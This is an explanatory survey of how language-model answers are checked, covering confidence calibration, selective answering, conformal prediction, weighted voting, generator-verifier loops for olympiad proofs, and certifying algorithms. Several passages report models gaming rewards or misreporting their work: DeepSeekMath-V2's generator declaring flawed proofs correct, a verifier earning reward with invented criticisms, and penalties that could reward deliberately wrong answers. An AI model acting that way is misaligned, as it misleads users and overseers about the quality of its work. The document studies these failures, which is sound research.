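Most models that give a numeric confidence score give a high one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a score from 90 to 100. In one test condition, 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 83% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely and was close to calibrated in the same condition.

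Some models do much better than they would by stating the same high confidence every time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions cannot be answered without direct knowledge of an obscure fact, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

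The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score may come partly from answering well. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, and stating 82.7% confidence in every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated confidence must have contained information about which answers were wrong.

### Training a model to state accurate confidence

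Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution and confidence makes no difference. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is smallest at q = p, where it equals p(1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

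A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest probabilities, but it would not work here because the model could sometimes earn a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.5 − ln 2, or about −0.19, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence, using a version of HotpotQA with the relevant paragraphs removed from some questions. Its calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37 with the ordinary reward, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average calibration error of 0.21, which is still large but lower than the 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 for the base model. On HotpotQA, the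 ordinarily trained model's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.36, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the trained confidence statements did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69).

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier penalty without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, the method takes the probability the model assigns to each confidence score from 0 to 100, calculates the expected squared error and adjusts the model to reduce it. Average calibration error over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model.

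These methods may not fully stop stated confidence from clustering near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 0.2 learns very little about when 0.2 would be appropriate. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the reward of Damani and colleagues, calibration error fell but AUROC did not improve. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on an equal number of examples at each confidence level before reinforcement learning. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, this improved both calibration and ranking while accuracy stayed similar.

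Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found the same problem in a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Before training, 97.7% of its stated confidences were at the top of the scale, with an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier reading the model's internal states reached 0.805 on the same task, which suggests that the model had useful information its stated confidence left out. Cacioli trained the model to state the share of its ten sampled answers that were correct. The preregistered attempt failed because a filter had removed the questions the model usually got wrong, leaving almost no examples of low confidence. Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774, but this result was exploratory, and the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%.

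### Answering only some questions

A system with a useful confidence score can answer the questions with the highest scores and decline the rest. This is called selective answering, and it trades the share of questions answered for accuracy on those questions. Cacioli's retrained model was right on 49.7% of about 1,000 trivia questions. It gave 95% confidence on half of them and was right on 77% of that half. Retraining had lowered the model's overall accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, but a user who preferred no answer to a wrong one might accept that.

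Someone still has to choose the cutoff. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose it from labelled examples so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. For each of K possible cutoffs, the procedure counts the n labelled answers that pass and the w wrong ones among them, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate:

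bound = w/n + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)

The system uses the most permissive cutoff whose bound is below the limit, and if no cutoff qualifies, it reports that the limit is unattainable. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With K = 20 and δ = 5%, the bound is 9.5% if 1,000 answers pass and 40 are wrong. If 100 pass and four are wrong, the observed error rate is still 4%, but the bound rises to 21%. Dong and Shinnou also offer an exact version that is often tighter on small samples. The guarantee holds for any score, though a poor one leads to fewer answers.

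*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some methods limit the joint probability that a system answers and is wrong. That probability is only 5% for a system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those wrong, so a guarantee that keeps it low can still leave readers with unreliable answers. Dong and Shinnou limit the error rate among the answers given, which is what a reader would care about.

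### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It needs a score for how badly a candidate fits the model's output, such as one minus the candidate's probability. Given 99 labelled questions, the procedure scores the right answer to each and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold. For a new question, it returns every candidate that scores at or below the threshold. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, meaning that the order of the 100 questions carries no information, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set therefore contains the right answer with a probability of at least 90%.

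This argument makes no assumption about the quality of the model, and a weak model produces larger sets. But the guarantee applies to the average over questions, not to any particular one. For free text, the candidate answers also have to be found. If they come from sampling, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* notes, the method can't guarantee more coverage than the share of labelled questions for which the samples included the right answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a different method, from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), that makes a claim less specific until it meets the guarantee.

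Exchangeability is easy to break by accident. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro with a coverage target of 90%. When the settings matched those used for the labelled questions, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the temperature or numerical precision differed, the average fell to 63.9%, with a worst case of 50.8%, even though the questions and trained models were the same. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target, so an operator can't apply a standard correction and would have to recalibrate after every change of settings.

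### Weighting votes by confidence

In the original self-consistency experiments, token probabilities were too similar across samples to be useful as weights. Taubenfeld and colleagues got around this by magnifying the differences. In their method, confidence-informed self-consistency, sample i has a confidence score cᵢ and a weight of

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T)

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. T is separate from the sampling temperature, and the researchers tuned it on 10% of the data. A very high T gives every sample the same weight, as in a plain vote. A very low T lets the single most confident sample decide.

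The researchers tested nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four benchmarks. When they weighted each vote by its P(True) score, five samples matched the accuracy of 8.4 samples in a plain vote on average, a saving of 41%, and ten samples matched 18.6, a saving of 46%. With the same number of samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.6% for five samples and 1.1% for ten in relative terms, so the method mainly saves computation.

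The best-calibrated score helped least:

| Score | Calibration error | Right sample scored above wrong one on the same question | Samples saved with ten weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

(The calibration errors were measured after a standard rescaling of each score.) For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If every answer to an easy question got a score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one got 0.05, the scores would be perfectly calibrated and excellent for deciding which questions to decline. But they would be useless for weighting votes, because all the samples for one question would get the same weight. Even P(True) ranked the right sample higher only 62% of the time,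 not far above chance.

### How measurement changes the winner

Researchers disagree about which score is best, partly because they measure the scores differently. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability for five models on four datasets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. When the answer followed the question alone, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, the AUROC for token probability was 0.757. The average token score also rose from 0.149 to 0.732. In eight of the 20 model-dataset combinations, the change reversed which score ranked answers better by a statistically clear margin.

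This is a good reason to distrust general claims that one kind of score beats another. It's a weaker objection to using a score, since a developer can keep the prompt fixed and check the score on labelled examples from the intended task. But users of commercial models often have little published evidence about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

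### Scores for the three example questions

The answer distributions for Questions A, B and C determine both spread-based scores. The figures below assume a very large number of samples.

| | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | 1.75 | right |
| Question B | 60% | 0.9 or slightly more | wrong |
| Question C | 95% | 0.2 | wrong |

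Both scores flag A strongly, flag B weakly and pass C, although the answer to A is right and the answers to B and C are wrong. A system that voted and then withheld any answer with less than 50% agreement would withhold the answer to A and return the other two. These three questions were chosen to be awkward, so they don't refute a score that ranks answers fairly well on average, but they show that its usefulness depends on how often each kind of question comes up.

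Weighting the votes could correct B, but only if samples with the right answer had, on average, more than twice the weight of those with the popular wrong answer. For C, they would need more than 19 times the weight. P(True) and stated confidence don't depend on how much the samples vary, so in principle either could be low on C. But the model would have to detect, when rating the answer, the misreading it missed when writing it. Dong and Shinnou's procedure offers a statistical guarantee, but with semantic entropy as the score, C would still pass almost any cutoff. The only protection is that similar errors among the labelled examples count towards the permitted error rate.

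## The case for generator-verifier loops: checking is easier than solving

A verifier reads the reasoning behind an answer, whereas a vote counts only final answers. Supporters of generator-verifier loops expect this to help because, for many tasks, finding a flaw in a proposed solution is easier than finding a solution.

### Where checking is easier

Sudoku is a standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. Filling in the grid takes many trials, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that preparation can make checking even easier. An answer key makes answers to a competition problem trivial to check, and good tests make a program much easier to check.

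*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to long chains of reasoning. A solver has to find a chain of steps that leads to the conclusion, while a checker only has to test each step in a given chain. If a proof takes ten steps, with five plausible options at each, there are nearly ten million possible chains, but the checker has only ten steps to examine. This example exaggerates the difference, because a good solver doesn't search blindly and a single step can be hard to check.

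The idea is much older than language models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces it to the distinction in psychology between recognizing something and recalling it, and to the P versus NP problem in computer science. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe it can't, but even a proof of this would apply only to problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it wouldn't establish that checking is easier in general.

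Wei also lists tasks where checking has no advantage. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet works would take years. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) adds that solving gets easier as the number of right answers grows, because a solver needs only one of them. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures, but no known algorithm can quickly decide for every pair whether their structures differ. A loop can avoid some of these difficulties if the verifier rejects any answer it can't follow and asks for a clearer one, although it will then reject some right answers.

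Factual questions are a more common case in which checking can be as hard as answering. The answer "Canberra" comes with no working to examine, so a verifier without access to sources must already know the capital of Australia. *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at answering them. The paper attributes this to how well the training data covered those facts and argues that checking can still be easier for other facts.

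Experiments on language models support the claim that checking is easier than solving in mathematics. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used the puzzle of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Small models learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce valid routes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three leading models graded each step of their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. The share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A model that marked every step as right would get the same figure for both, so the higher share means only that the models rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

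A reported flaw is also easier to check than an approval. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike notes that judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding the bug. To confirm that a program has no bugs, a second reader has to search the whole program again.

### Four designs

The simplest design samples N answers, has a verifier score each one, and returns the highest-scoring answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built an early version at OpenAI, described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. Using this verifier to choose among 100 solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

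Unlike a vote, this method can return an answer that appears only once, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the experiment, accuracy rose with up to 400 candidates and then fell, probably because larger pools were more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored highly. A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often relied on rough cues instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

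*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) addresses cases where a model produces a right answer but the verifier fails to pick it. It combines many unreliable verifiers into one score, which reduced this shortfall by 14.5% on average. The paper calls the shortfall the "generation-verification gap", a phrase other researchers use for the advantage of checking over solving.

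In a second design, the verifier estimates the probability that each step is right, and the program multiplies these probabilities and picks the solution with the highest product. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77, and if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.24. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained such a verifier on 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used it to choose among 100 samples for each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science. It chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a plain vote. In calculus, however, the verifier trained on final answers did worse than the vote, scoring 68.9% against 80%.

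In a third design, a model writes a draft, criticizes it, and uses the criticism to write a new draft. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used a single model for all three steps, with no extra training, for up to four rounds. GPT-4's score on writing a sentence that contained 20 to 30 given concepts rose from 15% to 45%, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. A missing concept is easier to notice than a wrong operation in a fluent calculation. On the mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Accuracy rose by more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, which shows that the models could fix some errors they had failed to notice.

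A revision can keep part of the original solution. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction*, trained a small verifier to find the first doubtful step. The generator keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. With GPT-4o and up to five rounds, this method averaged 94.1% on eight mathematics tests, against 91.7% for the best of ten samples, and used 77.8% fewer tokens. Revision can also spoil a right answer. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on GSM8K, the method corrected 13.7% of the answers and spoiled 5.3%. An older method without a trained verifier corrected 9.5% and spoiled 14.5%.

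The fourth design repeats checking and revision until the verifier accepts an answer or the system reaches a limit. Its designer has to decide how many approvals count as acceptance, how many rounds to allow, and whether to return anything if the verifier never accepts.

### Huang and Yang's Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs, so a correct final answer is not enough. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop from existing models without further training. The same model serves as both solver and verifier, in separate calls with different prompts:

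1. The solver writes a proof.
2. The solver reviews its draft and improves it.
3. The verifier checks the proof step by step and lists any problems.
4. An optional call reviews the list and removes mistaken complaints.
5. The solver revises the proof, which goes back to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof once it has passed verification five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

The solver is prompted to report a partial result if it can't find a complete proof. The verifier is prompted not to repair anything and to classify each problem as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error, such as a false deduction, breaks the argument, so the verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks any independent parts. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a sufficient argument, so the verifier assumes the step holds and continues. One report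 can therefore cover several problems, which gives the solver more feedback for its next revision.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 of the 42 points. Without the loop, choosing the best of 32 solutions had scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. In the first experiments, Gemini received general hints on two problems, such as to try induction, but it later solved both without hints by using more computation. All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid must lie entirely to one side of certain uncovered squares.

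Huang and Yang published the proofs so that others could check them. An independent test by the group MathArena is stronger evidence, because it ran the published code on a university competition held after the code's release. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. The loop clearly improved the results, but it also used more computation and different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification.

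### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the verifier's verifier

Huang and Yang relied on their models' existing ability to check work, but in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained that ability directly. They started with 17,503 problems from an online collection of competitions, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0.

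The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws, and gives a score s′. If the mathematicians' score is s, the verifier's reward is

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its reply has the required format. This has an obvious weakness. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because its third step is false. A verifier that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in the seventh step still gets the full reward. Its score would be right, but its criticism would be useless to a generator trying to fix the proof.

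Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians first rated a set of analyses on whether the reported flaws were real and whether they justified the verifier's score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its rating became a second factor in the verifier's reward, so the verifier received little reward for a correct score supported by invented reasons. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied these ratings, so some of the increase may reflect the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rated highly.

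At first, the generator's reward was just the verifier's score for its proof. But when the generator was asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. It could still improve its proofs when given outside criticism.

To correct this, they made self-assessment part of the reward. The generator writes a proof and then an analysis with its own score s′. If s is now the verifier's score for the proof and m is the rating of the generator's analysis, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

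reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The table shows the reward for an analysis with the top rating (m = 1). An analysis that defends a false claim would probably get a lower rating, which would reduce the reward further.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
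| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns a higher reward than claiming it is correct, but finding and fixing the flaw earns much more than either. Unlike the Brier penalty, the formula doesn't reward accurate probabilities. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, the generator does best by claiming 1, so it can give itself a 1 despite considerable doubt.

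As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each new proof, they collected many independent analyses and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. A proof got the lowest score reported if enough analyses with that score passed the check, and it got 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. They sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It depends on the asymmetry that Leike describes, because the meta-verifier only has to confirm flaws that the analyses have already reported.

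The finished model could both write and verify proofs. For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its analyses, choosing first those that reported problems, and wrote a revision for every pair. The search ended when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. At this stage, training and separate verification calls addressed the model's tendency to approve its own proofs, without a second model.

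According to the mathematicians who graded the results, the system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90, and 73.8% on China's 2024 national olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify real flaws in its own proof, which is much better for a user than a confident wrong proof.

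### How much comes from selection and how much from revision

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that took part in IMO 2026, where official graders marked its proofs. It used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on example proofs and verifications, and one trained by reinforcement learning. In the first round, the three models wrote 384 proofs per problem under eight prompts. The two specially trained versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If it accepted none, it selected up to 16 of the best proofs and wrote 192 revisions using the verifiers' criticisms. This continued for up to eight rounds, and a larger panel chose among the finalists.

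The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. First-round proofs earned 22 of these points and revised proofs earned eight, seven of them on Problem 2. Without revision, the system would have missed gold unless its best first-round proof for that problem had earned at least six points.

The table covers experiments on 30 other problems and shows the total score of the top-ranked proof for each. Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) served as the jury.

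| First-round proofs per problem | Rounds of revision | Score out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 from the reinforcement-learning version | none | 135 |
| 256 from the reinforcement-learning version | none | 139 |
| 128 from that version, 64 from the fine-tuned version | none | 159 |
| 384 from three versions | none | 158 |
| 384 from three versions | up to seven | 188 |

Doubling the number of proofs from one version added four points, while adding a smaller number from a second version added 24. Revision then added roughly 30 more, though we can't be exact because only one version judged the proofs in the rows without revision. These totals also don't isolate the benefit of selection, which would require the average score of an unselected proof. If only accepted proofs count, the score rises from 91 after the first round to 167 after the third. This overstates the value of revision because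 many problems already had a good proof that the strict panel had not accepted, and those problems count as zero.

Selecting too early can also discard a flawed proof that contains the right idea and that revision could fix. Moshkov and colleagues tested a low-compute filter that judged each first-round proof three times and kept only the best 32. They applied it to problems that the full system had solved by revision, and in 44% of cases it discarded the proof that had eventually led to the accepted one.

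The acceptance rule is strict because a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false rejection usually only delays the search, since the proof remains available for revision. In a test on 300 mostly difficult proofs, the panel accepted 1.1% of those the jury considered wrong and rejected 81.3% of those the jury considered right. At the competition, the search stopped early on four problems, and all four proofs received full marks. On the other two, it ran until time was up, and the best proofs received one point each.

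Even so, the system overestimated its total at about 32 points, and the jury of other models made the same mistake, giving too much credit for Problems 3 and 6. In the development experiments, the three Nemotron versions gave one wrong proof full marks in all 24 judgments, although an explicit counterexample refutes it.

### Verifying the three example questions

A verifier might solve the question again and accept only a matching answer. If it uses the same model and gives each possible answer as often as the generator does, the loop amounts to a vote in which two samples must agree. In the table, we assume that the system keeps drawing new pairs of answers until a pair matches.

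| | Chance that a single sample is right | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Question A | 40% | 73% |
| Question B | 30% | about 20% |
| Question C | at most 5% | at most 0.3% |

As with a larger vote, recomputing helps on Question A and hurts on Questions B and C.

A verifier that examines the reasoning can do better on Question B if it doesn't share the misconception. The generator produces the right answer in some samples, and the verifier only has to recognize one. If it accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right about 63% of the time.

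A more capable verifier may help, but not always. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on mathematics, knowledge and logic questions, using each as both generator and verifier. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying them, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Errors by strong generators were also harder to detect than errors by weak ones, so a verifier may need replacing when the generator improves.

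For Question C, the verifier has to reread the question. The scoring rules for DeepSeekMath-V2 give 0 to a proof that fails to address the problem, but a verifier that repeats the generator's misreading would not apply that rule. The verifier in Google DeepMind's Aletheia agent passed 50 valid answers to misread questions.

Some misreadings do cause visible errors in the working. Wu and colleagues describe a problem in which Mary has 100 clients on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 in total over three days. The model took 500 to be the number on the third day and wrote 100 + 150 + 500 = 500. A verifier could catch the false sum by checking the addition, without noticing the misreading. The argument in Question C contains no such contradiction, so a verifier can find the mistake only by comparing the answer with what the user asked.

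## The case for external checks: evidence must be open to rechecking

A user who accepts an answer because it won a vote, received a high confidence score or passed a verifier's check is trusting the models that produced those results. Supporters of external checks therefore treat all such results as testimony. Testimony can be good evidence, but they argue that more of it never gives the user a way to check the answer.

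### Several copies of the morning paper

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time, so he calls to mind a page of the timetable. Justification, Wittgenstein writes, "consists in appealing to something independent", and the mental image can't confirm the memory if the man can't test it. Wittgenstein compares relying on such an image to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that its contents are true.

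Wittgenstein's passage is part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes as his attack on the idea of a language that only one person could understand, and is not about testimony in general. Applying it to repeated answers extends his argument, and the analogy is imperfect. Copies of a newspaper match whether or not the story is true, much like samples from a model at a temperature near zero. At higher temperatures the samples can differ, so their agreement may carry some information.

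Goldman works out in *Experts* (2001) when a second opinion adds evidence. He considers a layperson who can't judge a claim directly and must decide how far to trust the experts who believe it. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but a thousand of them provide no more evidence than he does alone.

The reason lies in Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the facts that the first and second experts believe it. Then

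odds of H after hearing both = prior odds × P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H)

If the prior odds of a claim are even and the first expert believes 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, that expert's belief raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A blind follower always agrees, whether or not the claim is true, so the follower's agreement leaves the probability at 80%. Agreement from a second expert who is equally accurate and errs independently multiplies the odds by 4 again, which raises the probability to 94%. If the second expert instead agrees with 90% of the first expert's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to 86%.

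The last ratio can be 1 even if the second expert often disagrees with the first. Someone who adopts the first expert's opinions at random 40% of the time adds no evidence, because they are as likely to adopt a false opinion as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

By this test, agreement between models can be evidence. A second sample adds evidence if right answers are more likely to recur than wrong ones, and a verifier does if it approves a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Goldman describes an expert who studies another's reasons, looks for objections and agrees only after rebutting them, which is how a verifier is supposed to work. But a layperson can't tell from the agreement alone whether agreement is more likely when the answer is right than when it is wrong, so they need some other reason to think it is.

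Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle as a general rule and argues that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. If followers chose their guru after comparing several, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable. Similarly, a developer may choose a language model after testing it against others. The evidence then comes from the tests, and drawing more samples from the model doesn't add to it.

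### Right and wrong answers with the same verdicts

The central argument for external checks doesn't depend on how the experts or models influence one another:

1. An aggregation rule takes a set of verdicts, such as 20 votes, and turns them into a decision or a score. It has no other information.
2. If a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another have the same set of verdicts, the rule must treat them alike.
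3. The verdicts don't show how often such answers are right. To find out, someone has to collect cases in which the right answer is known and count.
4. The count gives a success rate for a class of questions. It doesn't show whether a particular answer in the class is right.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled questions on which all 20 samples agreed, and the agreed answer was right on 970 of them. If a new question resembles these, a unanimous answer has about a 97% chance of being right. But the 30 wrong answers were also unanimous, so recounting or reweighting the votes could not have identified them. Similarly, Question C, on which 95% of samples share a wrong answer, produces the same vote counts as a question on which 95% are right.

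Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consensus is Not Verification*. Voting gave no consistent gain in accuracy in their experiments. They argue that when errors are correlated, no rule that uses only internal signals can reliably distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether outputs from other models were valid. All 14 correctly passed about 58% of the valid outputs, but all 14 also missed the fault in 26% of the invalid ones. If we count a miss as an approval, the chance that a unanimously approved output is valid depends on the share of all outputs that are valid. The chance is 69% when half the outputs are valid and 95% when 90% are. Only labelled examples can show which figure applies, because the 14 approvals look the same in both cases.

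Agreement between model judges doesn't establish that their labels are correct. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), three model judges labelled whether outputs asserted given statements, and every pair agreed on at least 95% of the 10,992 items. The paper treats this as evidence of reliability and leaves validity to a comparison with human labels. A system can also raise an alarm when judges disagree so often that they can't all be accurate. But *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) points out that logic can't identify which judge is wrong, and that there is no alarm when all the judges make the same mistake.

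Adding a model that reads the question and the reasoning could improve the rule, but that model is another judge, and its output is another verdict. The extra verdict may separate some answers that previously looked alike, but the same argument then applies to the larger set of verdicts.

The argument does not establish how often right and wrong answers produce the same verdicts. If they rarely do, verdicts are very useful. The argument also applies to many external checks, since a correct program and a faulty one can pass the same tests. The only exception is evidence that a wrong answer cannot have.

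### Programs that prove their answers

Computer scientists have designed programs to produce this kind of evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an answer y with a witness w, an easily checked proof that y is right for x. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts or rejects the answer.

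The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. For 84 and 30, an ordinary program returns 6. A certifying one also returns the numbers −1 and 3, because

6 = (−1 × 84) + (3 × 30)

The checker confirms this equation and confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The user needs to understand this short argument, but not how the program found −1 and 3 or why such numbers always exist.

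Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after an embarrassing bug in their software library, LEDA. In 1991, the library gained a program for deciding whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without any lines crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a network that the program had classified as impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but they needed several days to find the error in the program.

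The revised program returns evidence for whichever answer it gives. If a network can be drawn without crossing lines, the program returns a description of the layout, and the checker counts the regions to confirm this. If not, the program returns a part of the network that matches one of two patterns known to require crossings. The program has about 900 lines of code and its checkers have 130. In another LEDA module, the program has 280 lines and the checker has 26. A short checker is much easier to get right, and sometimes a programmer can formally prove it correct.

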